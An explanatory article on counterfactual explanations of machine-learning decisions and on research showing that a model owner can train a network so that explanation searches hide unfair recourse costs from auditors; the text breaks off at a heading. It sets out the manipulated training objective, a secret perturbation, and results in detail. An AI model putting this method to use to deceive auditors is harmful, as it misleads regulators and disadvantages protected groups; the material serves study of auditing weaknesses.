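# Can counterfactual explanations of black-box models be manipulated through the training objective?

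## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how is one found?

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a single decision of a machine-learning model by describing a changed case that the model would have decided differently. If a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, for example, the explanation might be, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions. They wanted something that a refused person could use without understanding the model. Even the small neural network in their first experiment had 941 weights, and a description of what those weights do would mean little to the people it scores. A counterfactual states only how the output depends on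 facts about the person, so that she can understand the decision, contest it, or do something about it before she applies again.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a model's owner can train the model so that these explanations mislead. The manipulation depends on how a computer finds the explanation, and on a difference between two claims that the applicant will probably take to be the same.

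The first claim is that the model would approve the same applicant at £45,000. Researchers call this validity, and checking it takes one query to the model with the changed data. For a model f that outputs a probability of approval between 0 and 1, Slack and colleagues count a counterfactual as valid if f is above 0.5. The second claim, usually unstated, is that £45,000 is about the lowest salary that would get her approved. This is called minimality here. If £33,000 would have been enough, the sentence is still true, but the applicant may spend years trying to earn an extra £12,000 that she didn't need.

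Wachter and colleagues described minimality in terms of the "closest possible world". In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) made this precise by defining the nearest counterfactual as the point closest to the person's data among all points on which the model decides differently. No single query can establish that a point is the nearest, because the model must also refuse every closer point. Most models approve many different versions of a person, so a valid counterfactual is much easier to find than the nearest one.

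In causal inference, a "counterfactual" is what would have happened to a person had something been different, including any knock-on effects. Here, a program just edits a row of data and runs the model again, without tracing those effects. The sentence about £45,000 holds everything else fixed, although someone who moves to a better-paid job also starts with no years of service, which the model may count against her. Wachter and colleagues chose this simplification deliberately, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues point out in *CARLA*, a software library for comparing these methods, that searches which ignore the links between features underestimate the effort a change takes.

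### The objective and the distance

To look for a counterfactual, a program needs a number that falls as a candidate gets better. The usual choice is

G(x, x_cf) = λ (f(x_cf) − 1)² + d(x, x_cf)

where x is the person's data, x_cf is the candidate, d is a distance and λ is a positive weight. The first term measures how far the candidate is from certain approval. Leaving λ aside, it is 0.64 where f is 0.2, 0.16 where f is 0.6, and zero where f is 1. The second term grows with every change to the data. One term pulls the candidate towards approval and the other pulls it back towards the person, and λ settles which of them wins.

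A distance has to add changes in pounds to changes in years, so it needs a common unit. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the middle value in the data:

d(x, x_cf) = Σ_q |x^q − x_cf^q| / MAD_q, with MAD_q = median_i |x_i^q − median_j x_j^q|

The index q runs over the features, and i and j run over the people in the data set.

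Suppose the bank has data on five people with incomes of £22,000, £28,000, £32,000, £40,000 and £60,000. The median is £32,000. The absolute gaps from it are £10,000, £4,000, £0, £8,000 and £28,000, and the median of those gaps, the MAD, is £8,000. The same five people have spent 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12 years in their current jobs. The median is 4 years, the gaps are 3, 2, 0, 3 and 8, and the MAD is 3 years. The applicant earns £30,000 and has been in her job for 2 years. A counterfactual with £45,000 and 2 years is at a distance of 15,000/8,000 = 1.875 from her. Another, with £38,000 and 5 years, is at a distance of 8,000/8,000 + 3/3 = 2, so the first is slightly nearer. Without the scaling, the distances would be 15,000 and 8,003, and the second would be nearer.

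The MAD is also less sensitive to extreme values than the standard deviation. If the top earner made £600,000 instead of £60,000, the MAD of income would still be £8,000, but the standard deviation would jump from about £13,000 to about £228,000, and almost any raise would count as a tiny change. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to give answers in which only a few features change. Wachter and colleagues compared distances on the records of law students. With squared, unscaled differences, and with race held to its two recorded values, their search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD distance, it left grades unchanged and altered the entrance exam score and, for the black students, race.

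The loan example also shows why λ has to rise. Say the model gives the applicant a probability of 0.2 as she is and 0.6 at £45,000.

| λ | G if nothing changes | G at £45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.035 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 2.195 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 2.515 |

At λ = 1 and λ = 2, the search objective is lowest at the original point, which is not an explanation. The approved point has the lowest value only at λ = 4. The right λ differs from person to person and isn't known in advance, so Slack and colleagues start at 1, run the search for 1,000 steps, double λ if the candidate's score is still on the wrong side of 0.5, and repeat until they have a counterfactual.

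Too large a λ also causes problems. Suppose the model gives 0.7 at £48,000. With λ = 8, G is 2.97 at that point and 3.155 at £45,000, so the search would prefer the bigger raise even though the smaller one is enough. This happens because the squared term keeps shrinking as the model's confidence rises beyond what the applicant needs. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, objected to the squared term for this reason and replaced it with a hinge loss, a penalty that drops to zero once the model's score passes a fixed threshold. Even a perfect minimiser of G may therefore not be the nearest counterfactual, and a bigger problem in practice is that the usual methods don't guarantee finding a perfect minimiser.

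### Hill-climbing and local minima

With dozens of features, a program cannot try every candidate, so most searches for neural networks work step by step. The program starts with one candidate, commonly the person's own data, and calculates how G would change if each feature moved a little. It then shifts the candidate slightly in the direction that lowers G fastest, and repeats this until no small step lowers G further. Slack and colleagues call these methods hill-climbing, although they minimize G as written above.

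Because each step uses only the slope at the current point, the search can stop at a local minimum, a point that is better than all nearby points but possibly much worse than one further away. If G were convex, shaped like a single bowl, the search would lead to the same lowest value from every starting point.

The distance term is such a bowl, with its bottom at x, but f can give G other valleys. In a linear model, the probability of approval rises steadily in one direction, and all approved points lie on one side of a flat boundary. A neural network stacks many non-linear units, and its probability of approval can rise, dip and rise again as one feature grows. Its approved region may have an irregular edge or separate pockets, which can each create a valley in G. If the bank's network also approved a small pocket of cases around £32,000 and 3 years in the job, that pocket would be only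 about 0.58 away from our applicant on the MAD distance, compared with 1.875 for the raise to £45,000. If the slope at x leads towards the raise, the search goes there and misses the pocket. A search that started with a few more months of job tenure might find the pocket instead. The manipulation exploits this dependence on the starting point.

The search can get stuck at its starting point, x. Because d uses absolute differences, G has a sharp kink at x, and any small move away from x immediately increases d. The search gets stuck when the first term doesn't fall fast enough to offset that increase. Slack and colleagues had this problem particularly with the 2017 method. In those cases they switched to an optimiser with momentum, which carries the candidate past such points.

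Because a search can get stuck in a local minimum, Wachter and colleagues ran each one from several random starts and kept the best result. The main experiments of 2021 did not do this. More starts make it more likely that the search finds the best counterfactual, but a better one may still lie among the points that no run visited. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient-based methods as incomplete, since they may return a counterfactual that isn't the best one or fail to return a valid one at all. In the benchmark by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the 2017 method succeeded for only half of the cases on a neural network trained on census income data. It succeeded every time on a logistic regression for the same data and on both kinds of model for a credit data set.

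### Four searches, and the exact alternative

Slack and colleagues tested their manipulation against four hill-climbing searches, which differ mainly in what they add to the objective.

The search described so far, which uses G with the MAD distance, is the Wachter search. Its sparse variant replaces the MAD distance with an elastic net, which is the sum of the absolute differences plus the sum of the squared differences. This combination is meant to select a few features efficiently when there are many.

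*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) introduced the prototype-guided search to avoid unrealistic counterfactuals, such as a house that a model values above £500,000 because it has more bedrooms, even though its floor area is still that of a cheap house. The search adds a term that pulls the candidate towards a prototype, a typical member of the desired class. In the 2021 tests, the prototype is the nearest case that the model classifies positively.

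DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards differences among them, so that a person who cannot change her income might see one that changes her savings instead. It also replaces the squared term with the hinge loss. Slack and colleagues used it to generate four counterfactuals per person and kept the closest.

Exact methods use a solver instead of hill-climbing. Karimi and colleagues translate the model and the distance into logical formulae, then use the solver to check whether there is an approved point within distance δ of the person. The solver returns either such a point or a proof that none exists. A binary search then reduces δ if a point was found and increases it if not, halving the remaining interval each time. With distances scaled to run from 0 to 1, ten checks locate the nearest counterfactual to within a thousandth,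 and the last proof that no point exists certifies that nothing lies closer than the lower bound. A related approach writes the same problem as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Bilkhoo and colleagues note that if a counterfactual exists, the solver is guaranteed to return a valid and optimal one. Both approaches guarantee optimality, which makes exact search an obvious candidate for a defence against manipulation.

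The obstacle is computing time. Finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard even for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, so no known method is fast in every case. In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave an exact solver limited time on each of 9,000 problems, which paired a refused case with a distance measure, using networks 2 to 32 layers deep. The solver proved it had found the nearest counterfactual in 3,448 of them (38%). Hill-climbing is therefore still widely used. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), which collects 27 current methods, describes the gradient-based ones as efficient and highly scalable, and the solver-based ones as often taking exponentially longer as data sets grow or models deepen.

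### Advice to one person, comparison of groups

The explanation advises the applicant on what to change. The difference between her data and the counterfactual is her recourse, the set of changes she would have to make to be approved. The distance d between the two is a proxy for the effort involved, and the literature calls it the cost of recourse. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that real effort is hard to measure and that researchers generally use an ad hoc distance instead. In the example above, a raise of £8,000 and three more years in the same job each count as a distance of exactly 1, however hard the applicant would find them. Searches often also hold fixed the features that a person cannot influence.

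An auditor can use the same numbers to compare groups. She collects everyone whom the model refused, runs a counterfactual search for each of them, and averages the cost separately for the protected group, the one that fairness rules are meant to protect (women, say), and for the non-protected group, which is everybody else. The difference between the two averages is the disparity. If refused women face an average cost of 2.4 and refused men 1.9, the disparity is 0.5, and women have further to go. Slack and colleagues, building on earlier work on equalising recourse, call a model recourse fair if

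| E_pr[d(x, A(x))] − E_np[d(x, A(x))] | ≤ τ

Here E_pr and E_np are averages over the refused members of the protected and the non-protected group, and A(x) is the counterfactual that the search A returns for person x. The user of the definition chooses the threshold τ. The model with a disparity of 0.5 passes at τ = 0.6 and fails at τ = 0.4. Because the averages cover only refused people, a model could turn down most women and hardly any men and still pass.

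Wachter and colleagues, who invented the method, had doubts about this second use. They thought large-scale statistical analysis would probably uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions could. They accepted that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but warned that one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect. Two years later, Mothilal and colleagues were more hopeful and recommended that fairness evaluators use counterfactuals to discover bias.

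The definition uses the distance from x to A(x), the point the search returns, which may not be the nearest counterfactual. Suppose the men in the example have nearby counterfactuals that the search misses because it stops at a local minimum further out. Their average measured distance rises from 1.9 to perhaps 2.4, the disparity falls to zero, and the model passes at any threshold. Anyone who knows where to start the search can still find the nearby counterfactuals.

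## How can the training objective be changed so that the explanations mislead?

Suppose a model scores people on a single feature, scaled so that one unit is a distance of 1, and has refused a man whose value is 0. The model approves everyone at or below −3 and everyone in a narrow pocket from 0.4 to 0.6. The score is 0.2 at 0 and rises by 0.1 with each unit to the left until it just passes 0.5 at −3, where it levels off. To the right of 0, the score keeps falling until it jumps to 0.9 inside the pocket.

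A hill-climbing search from 0 follows the slope, which leads left. With λ at 1, 2 or 4 the search doesn't move, because each step adds more distance than it saves on the approval term. With λ at 8 it gets as far as −1.75, where the model still refuses. With λ at 16 it reaches −3 and stops, at a cost of 3. The pocket has a far lower value of the search objective G, but G rises on the way there before it falls:

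| Point | Score | Distance from 0 | G at λ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | just above 0.5 | 3 | about 7 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 10.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 11.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

If we add δ = 0.5 to the man's data, the same search starts at 0.5, inside the pocket. The distance term now measures from 0.5, so it is zero at the start, and any small step would increase it. The search therefore stays there and returns 0.5. This counterfactual is 0.5 away from the man's real data, instead of 3. It is valid for him too, since the model approves anyone at 0.5. An exact search from 0 would have found the pocket without the shift and returned 0.4, the nearest counterfactual.

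Slack and colleagues illustrate this with two models trained on a toy data set. For each model, they plot the surface of G for one person and the path of the Wachter search across it. On the ordinarily trained model, the searches from x and x + δ reach the same minimum and require changes of similar size. The one-feature model would behave the same way without its pocket, because a search from 0.5 would also run left to −3. On the manipulated model, the search from x ends at a distant minimum and the search from x + δ at a closer one. In their loan example, δ changes a male applicant's age by half a year, and the search then finds recourse that requires much smaller changes from him.

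Ordinary training could produce a pocket like this by accident, but the altered objective produces the effect deliberately, for a whole group at once, in a model that still has to predict well.

### The owner's aim and the five terms

The model owner in this scenario wants to favour the non-protected group and still pass an audit. The auditor uses people's unmodified data to compare the average size of the changes that counterfactuals require in each group. The owner has a perturbation δ that the auditor lacks, a single vector with one entry per feature. The owner adds this same vector to each non-protected person's data before running the counterfactual search for them.

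Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make one number small, the classification loss. The owner needs four more quantities to be small as well:

| Aim | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | L(θ, D), the classification loss on the data D |
| Small disparity on unshifted data | (E_pr[d(x, A(x))] − E_np[d(x, A(x))])² |
| Cheap recourse for shifted non-protected people | E_np[d(x, A(x + δ))] |
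| Small perturbation | E_np[d(x, x + δ)] |
| Approval of the shifted points | E_np[(f(x + δ) − 1)²] |

E_pr, E_np and A(x) mean the same as in the definition of recourse fairness.

An earlier version of the disparity term was meant to make recourse fairer. In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta and Nokhiz (2019) added a penalty to the training objective so that people refused in one group would not have further to go than those refused in another. They measured recourse as a person's distance from the model's decision boundary, which is easy to calculate for a linear model, and extended the idea to settings where the exact distance can't be calculated. Slack and colleagues instead use the distance to the point where a particular search stops. Training can shrink a gap in boundary distances only by moving the boundary, but it can shrink a gap in search distances either that way or by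 changing where the search gets stuck.

The third term measures its distance from x, although the search runs on x + δ. The owner therefore can't lower it by making the shifted person's counterfactual close to the shifted data alone. It has to be close to the real person. Slack and colleagues describe the aim as an average cost for shifted non-protected people far below the protected group's average. Their formal constraint asks only that it be lower. (One sentence in their paper says that the term produces cheap counterfactuals for the protected group, but the formula and the results concern the non-protected group.)

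Some invented averages show what these two terms reward together.

| | Women | Men | Men with δ | Third term + squared disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 + 0.25 = 2.05 |
| Equal for everyone | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 |
| Manipulated | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| Cheap for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |

The manipulated model in the third row does much better than the evenly fair one in the second, and the last row does better still. The second row also breaks the constraint, since 2.0 is not below 2.0. No term in the objective directly rewards making recourse difficult, so whether training ends near the third row or the last depends on the data, the accuracy term and where training starts. No term covers protected people with δ added to their data either, so the objective doesn't determine how the perturbation would affect them.

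The last two terms are about δ itself. With the Wachter distance, d(x, x + δ) depends only on δ, so it is the same for every person. The approval term trains the model to give the shifted points a high score. Moving away from an approved point does little to improve the search's objective, so a search that starts there tends to return something close to x + δ. The distance from x to the returned point is then roughly the size of δ. In the one-feature example, both were 0.5.

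*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), a short workshop paper, lists the first four aims but omits the approval of the shifted points. The full version needs that term because it learns δ in a first stage of training, without running any search. Without the term, δ would appear only in the penalty on its own size, and the best perturbation would be zero.

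### Two stages of training

Two of the five terms contain the search A, which is itself a long optimisation. Wachter and colleagues presented the search as closely related to training. Training varies the weights with the data fixed, while the search varies one row of data with the weights fixed. The manipulation puts the search inside training, because the owner has to know where the searches would end after a change in the weights to know whether that change helps.

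Slack and colleagues therefore deal with the terms that don't involve the search first:

δ = argmin_δ min_θ L(θ, D) + E_np[(f(x + δ) − 1)²] + E_np[d(x, x + δ)]

Argmin means the value at which the expression is smallest. Training adjusts δ and θ together, and each step only has to run the model on the original and the shifted data. For the man in the one-feature example, δ = 0 gives an approval term of 0.64 and a size of 0, for a total of 0.64. With δ = 0.5, the terms are 0.01 and 0.5, for a total of 0.51. The near edge of the pocket, at δ = 0.4, gives a still lower total of 0.41. If the parameters can change too, training tends to move the pocket closer to him. The accuracy term counteracts this, because the model should still refuse him at 0 if the data label him a bad risk.

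It is harder to make one δ work for every refused person in the non-protected group. With a single feature, a shift that moves one man into a pocket of approval may give the next man the same value as another refused applicant. With dozens of features, many combinations of values occur in hardly any real person, and a network may be able to approve those without making many mistakes on the data. Research on image classifiers had already shown that tiny changes to a picture, called "adversarial perturbations", can make a network assign it to a different class. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that searching for these changes is essentially the same calculation as searching for counterfactuals. The attacker in that research usually takes the network as it is, whereas here the owner trains the network so that a chosen small change works.

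In the second stage, δ stays fixed and only θ changes:

θ = argmin_θ L(θ, D) + E_np[d(x, A_θ(x + δ))] + (E_pr[d(x, A_θ(x))] − E_np[d(x, A_θ(x))])²

subject to E_np[d(x, A_θ(x + δ))] < E_pr[d(x, A_θ(x))]

The subscript on A shows that the search result depends on the model's parameters. The objective no longer includes the term for the size of δ, because δ is now fixed. It also drops the approval term, but if the model began to reject the shifted points, the searches from them would have to go further, which would usually increase the second term.

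The first stage comes first because it leaves the shifted points with high scores, so the searches from them start close to where the owner wants them to end. The second stage then works on keeping the auditor's searches from finding the same nearby points and on equalising the groups, neither of which the first stage does. Fixing δ also simplifies the problem, because the owner then needs to know only how a search result responds to θ.

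Training in two stages also keeps the slow part short. Each update of θ in that part changes the model, so the owner has to run a new search for every person in the calculation. Each run takes 1,000 steps, and the man in the example needed five runs before λ was large enough. Slack and colleagues took 10,000 training steps in the first stage and 15 in the second.

### How a search result responds to the model

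To improve θ by gradient descent, the owner needs the derivative of each cost with respect to each parameter. By the chain rule, this depends on how the cost changes as the counterfactual moves, and on how the counterfactual moves as the parameter changes, written ∂A_θ(x)/∂θ. The first term follows directly from the distance formula. The second is harder to obtain because A is a program that returns a point, with no formula to differentiate.

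This kind of nested problem is called bilevel optimisation. Economists have studied it since the early 1950s as a contest in which a market leader plans around a follower's response. Here the model owner is the leader and the search is the follower. The owner needs the derivative of the search's result with respect to the model's parameters. Tracing it back through every step of the search would require the internal details of each program, and some searches don't use gradients. Slack and colleagues instead use implicit differentiation, which needs only the point where the search ends. Their proof follows results collected in *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (Gould, Fernando and colleagues, 2016).

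The derivation starts from a fact about the end point. If the search has converged, it has reached a stationary point, where the slope of G is zero in every direction:

∂G/∂x_cf = 0 at x_cf = A_θ(x)

Suppose the owner changes one parameter, θ_i, very slightly, and the search ends at the new bottom of the same valley. The slope there is zero as well. So the total change in the slope must be zero, and that change has two sources: θ_i affects the slope directly, and it also moves the point at which the slope is measured. Adding the two gives

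∂²G/∂θ_i∂x_cf + (∂²G/∂x_cf²) · ∂A_θ(x)/∂θ_i = 0

and solving for the last factor gives

∂A_θ(x)/∂θ_i = −(∂²G/∂x_cf²)⁻¹ · ∂²G/∂θ_i∂x_cf

The mixed derivative on the right measures how much a change in the parameter changes the slope of the counterfactual search's objective at the counterfactual. The second derivative measures how sharply that objective curves there. The same change in slope moves the minimum farther when the curve is flatter. With several features, the second derivative is a matrix, the Hessian, with one row and one column per feature, and dividing by it means multiplying by its inverse.

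A simple example shows that the formula works for small changes in θ. For a person at 0 and a model with score θz, with λ = 1 and a squared distance, the search objective is G = (θz − 1)² + z². Its slope in z is 2θ(θz − 1) + 2z, which is zero at z* = θ/(θ² + 1). At θ = 2, z* = 0.4, the second derivative in z is 2θ² + 2 = 10, and the mixed derivative is 4θz − 2 = 1.2, so dz*/dθ = −1.2/10 = −0.12. If θ rises to 2.1, the formula predicts a new counterfactual at 0.4 − 0.012 = 0.388. Minimising G directly gives 2.1/5.41, which is also about 0.388. The prediction is less accurate for a larger change. At θ = 3, the formula gives 0.28, while the correct value is 0.3.

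Given this sign, the owner should lower θ to move this counterfactual away from the person and make recourse look harder. At θ = 1.9, the counterfactual does move out to about 0.412. The second stage does the same with all the parameters and all the people at once. It adds up how changing each parameter would affect the distance to the counterfactual for the women, the men and the shifted men, then changes the parameters to lower the total objective.

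Gould and colleagues note that the same inverted Hessian can be used for every parameter, so having many parameters adds little to the work of inverting it. The number of features matters more, but Slack and colleagues used at most 99 in the search, which keeps inversion manageable. For larger feature sets, they suggest keeping only the diagonal of the matrix, which ignores interactions between features.

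### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that the search has converged. If it stops early, the slope isn't zero and the formula gives only an approximation, as Slack and colleagues acknowledge. A program with finite precision and a finite number of steps rarely reaches the exact solution, so *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021) defines a "Jacobian estimate", the same formula evaluated at the approximate solution. In the small case above, a search that stopped at 0.39 instead of 0.4 would give a mixed derivative of 1.12 and an estimate of −0.112, about 7% too small. An error like that would slow the training but not push it in the wrong direction.

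λ causes a different kind of error. The formula holds λ constant, but the program doubles it until the model approves. If a small change in the weights makes the search succeed at λ = 8 instead of 16, the counterfactual can jump, and the derivative at the old point doesn't include the jump.

The proof works even if the search does not find the best counterfactual, although the workshop paper defines A(x) as the argmin of G, the point where G is lowest. The derivation uses only the fact that the slope of G is zero where the search stops, and Gould and colleagues point out that any stationary point will do. The owner can therefore calculate how a merely local minimum moves. The attack requires this, because in the one-feature example a search from 0 that found the lowest point would return the near edge of the pocket, and the manipulation would fail.

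That generality has a drawback, because the slope is also zero at the top of a hill. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an outer variable u and an inner variable v. The outer objective is (u − 2)² + v², and v is supposed to minimise the inner objective, v⁴/4 − uv²/2. At u = 2 and v = 0, the outer objective has its lowest possible value, zero, and the inner slope is also zero. But when u = 2, the inner objective has a peak at v = 0, and its minima are at about v = ±1.41. If v is at a minimum of the inner objective, the best choice is u = 1.5, where the outer objective is 1.75. Four existing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested ended at points that were stationary for the inner problem but were not minima. Their method adds a check on the curvature, which guarantees a local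 minimum if every other stationary point has a direction of downward curvature. They describe the theory for non-convex inner problems as still in its infancy.

This is probably a minor problem for the manipulation. The methods in that comparison use the zero slope to choose the inner solution. Slack and colleagues use it only to differentiate at a point that a search has reached by going downhill, and such a search is unlikely to stop on a peak.

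A more serious limit arises when a function has several local minima. Gould and colleagues work through the function uv⁴ + 2u²v³ − 12v², where u is the parameter. At u = 1 it has stationary points in v at −3.31, 0 and 1.81. By their formula, as u grows, the first moves up at a rate of 0.20, the second stays still and the third moves down at a rate of 1.70. Each derivative is correct for its own point, but none determines which point a search will reach. Gould and colleagues advise taking care in an iterative method to track the corresponding solution from one step to the next.

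*Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps* (Arbel and Mairal, 2022) defines a "selection map" that takes the parameters and a starting point and returns the stationary point that the inner process reaches from there. If the starting point is already stationary, the map returns it unchanged. In these terms, the manipulation trains a model whose selection map sends x and x + δ to different points. The paper also shows that the map can be discontinuous. A small change in the parameters may turn a minimum into a saddle, a point from which some directions lead down, and the process then moves to a different point.

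The same can happen in the one-feature model. Suppose a training step changed the score near 0 so that it rose to the right all the way into the pocket. The auditor's search would then end at 0.4, and the distance to the counterfactual would drop from 3 to 0.4, so the manipulation would fail for that man. The derivative at −3 does not reflect this change because it depends only on the score near −3. The second stage can therefore steer a counterfactual within its valley, but the owner has to rerun the searches after each step to find out whether they stay in their valleys.

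The formula also requires an invertible Hessian. If the search objective is flat in some direction at its minimum, the curvature in that direction is zero and the position of the minimum isn't determined. With one feature, the formula would divide by zero. Arbel and Mairal observe that this requirement essentially restricts standard implicit differentiation to inner problems that have a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. They extend the method to a class of functions whose minima can form flat sets, provided that these sets keep their shape as the parameters change. For neural networks with many features, there is no general guarantee that the search objective meets either condition.

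### Kinks in the distance

The derivation also requires G to have second derivatives, but the Wachter distance lacks them at the kinks in its absolute differences, which can trap a search at its start. Everywhere else the absolute differences are linear, so they add no curvature.

If the small case uses absolute distance instead of squared distance, the objective becomes G = (θz − 1)² + |z|. For θ = 2, the minimum is at 0.375, away from the kink at 0, and the formula still works. The second derivative is 8, all of it from the approval term, and the mixed derivative is 1, which gives the correct result of −0.125. For θ = 0.4, moving away from 0 reduces the approval term by at most 0.8 per unit but adds 1 per unit of distance, so the search stays at 0. It would also stay there if θ changed slightly, so the true derivative is zero. Using the formula despite the kink would give 6.25.

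An absolute distance has a kink wherever a feature is unchanged, so counterfactuals found with it often lie on many kinks at once. Slack and colleagues assume in their proof that the slope is zero and don't treat the unchanged features separately. Their sparse and prototype-guided searches include squared differences, which add curvature in every direction but don't remove the kinks. With the plain Wachter distance, if the model is close to linear, the approval term curves only in the direction in which the score changes, so the Hessian has no inverse once two features have changed. DiCE's hinge loss adds another kink at the score where its penalty reaches zero, and a counterfactual can easily end up there.

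Statisticians had already solved a similar problem for the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. *Implicit differentiation of Lasso-type models for hyperparameter optimization* (2020) shows that the derivative then involves only the non-zero coefficients, as long as the matrix for those has an inverse. The same idea would apply here if the owner held the unchanged features fixed and used the formula for the rest. This is only a partial answer, because *Implicit differentiation for fast hyperparameter selection in non-smooth convex learning* (2021) relies on conditions which ensure that the solver identifies the right set of non-zero coefficients, and it deals with convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one. There is also no single derivative at the exact point where a coefficient is about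 to become non-zero. *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization* (2021) handles such cases by using a set of possible values, but it also requires a certain matrix to have an inverse.

The training signal in the second stage is therefore rougher than the lemma suggests, especially for the Wachter search and DiCE. A poor derivative could make the training fail, but it couldn't make a failed manipulation look successful, because Slack and colleagues measured costs by running the actual searches on people who were not in the training data. When they added δ, the average cost for the non-protected group fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 20.

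### What the owner has to know about the search

The training works against a particular search. The owner has to know what that search minimises, including the distance function and the value of λ at which it stopped, because the derivative contains G. This is more than the "black box access" that Slack and colleagues write is enough for their method, meaning that the owner can run the search and see the result without knowing how the program gets there. The starting point matters just as much. In the main experiments, every search starts from the data it receives, x or x + δ, and the whole effect depends on those two starts leading to different local minima.

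In the basic case, the owner trains the model against the same search that the auditor will use, so the owner has to know the search in advance. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor might keep the method private so that the companies under audit can't prepare for it. But they note that regulators often publish their tests, so that companies know what compliance involves and the public can see what the regulator checks. Their example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which puts detailed descriptions of its standard toxicity tests online, with references to the academic literature. They think fairness audits may well be public too. They leave open whether a model trained against one search would also mislead an auditor who used another.

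## How well did the manipulation work in experiments?

Slack and colleagues trained eight manipulated models in their main experiments, one for each combination of two data sets and four search methods. In all eight, adding δ before the search lowered the cost of recourse for refused members of the non-protected group. The reduction of up to 20 times cited in the abstract comes from a single model, and the reported reductions for the other seven are between 1.8 and 4.5 times.

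### Data sets and networks

Each row of Communities and Crime contains demographic and economic information about one US community, and the model predicts whether there is violent crime there. Approval means a prediction of low risk. The protected group is communities where more than half of the residents are black. Slack and colleagues point out that a community predicted to be high-risk could lose funding for desirable programmes, so its leaders would have a reason to want a better score. But the search can change all 99 features, including demographic ones that no town can decide to change, so the cost of recourse on this data set, which is a distance, is a poor measure of effort.

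German Credit is closer to the loan example. The model predicts whether an applicant is a high credit risk, and women are the protected group. The search changes only 7 of the 27 features, the numerical ones.

On both data sets, the researchers scaled the features to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, trained on 80% of the rows and measured the results on the other 20%. The public files contain 1,994 communities and 1,000 applicants, which leaves about 400 and 200 for testing. The average recourse costs include only the refused cases in each group, so the German Credit averages are based on dozens of people. The main tables have no margins of error.

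Each model is a neural network with four layers of 200 units. With 99 inputs, it has about 141,000 parameters, or nearly 90 for every community in the training data. A network this large can fit its decision boundary to individual cases. Slack and colleagues think the attack needs this excess flexibility, and the attack was weaker on smaller networks.

Slack and colleagues describe the training differently in the proceedings and the preprint. In the proceedings, the units use the tanh function, and training takes 10,000 steps in the first stage and 15 in the second. In the preprint, the units are ReLU, and the first stage takes 5,000 steps for Communities and Crime and 1,000 for German Credit. The second stage takes 100 steps, after which they keep the model with the smallest disparity on the training data. The main result tables in the two versions are identical to the last digit, so at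 most one of the descriptions can match the runs that produced those results.

The choice of unit matters because the formula for the training signal requires an invertible Hessian. A ReLU network is piecewise linear up to its final output, so its Hessian is often not invertible with the plain Wachter distance. Units based on tanh are curved everywhere, which makes this problem less likely. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to find out which version is right.

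### Results on Communities and Crime

| Search | Protected | Non-protected | Disparity | Non-protected with δ | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 0.37 | 1.76 | 20.1× |
| Sparse Wachter | 54.16 | 52.05 | 2.12 | 22.59 | 2.3× |
| Prototype-guided | 22.35 | 22.65 | 0.30 | 8.50 | 2.6× |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 6.99 | 9.57 | 4.5× |

In the first row, an auditor who runs the Wachter search on unshifted data finds average costs of 35.68 and 35.31 for the two groups, a gap of about 1%. If the owner adds δ to the non-protected communities and runs the same search, the average cost for those communities drops to 1.76.

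The rows are not comparable because each search measures distance differently. The sparse variant adds squared differences to absolute ones, which exaggerates the ratio. If every change shrank by half, the absolute part of the distance would also halve, but the squared part would fall to a quarter. The changes in the second row therefore shrank by less than a factor of 2.3. The prototype-guided distance also includes the gap between the counterfactual and the prototype, which isn't a change anyone has to make.

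The DiCE model doesn't hide its disparity very well. Its gap of 6.99 is 14% of the protected group's cost, and an auditor might well ask about it. Slack and colleagues write that the disparity is "very small in most cases" and that the models would look fair to auditors, but they don't set a threshold τ for these experiments, so there is no formal test for the models to pass or fail.

Slack and colleagues suggest that the Wachter search is much easier to manipulate here because its objective is simpler, whereas the prototype-guided search also has to stay close to real data. They did not test this explanation. They attribute the stronger results on Communities and Crime to the dataset's 99 searchable features, compared with 7 on German Credit. They tested this by removing features from the search, and the effect weakened.

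### Comparison with an unmodified model

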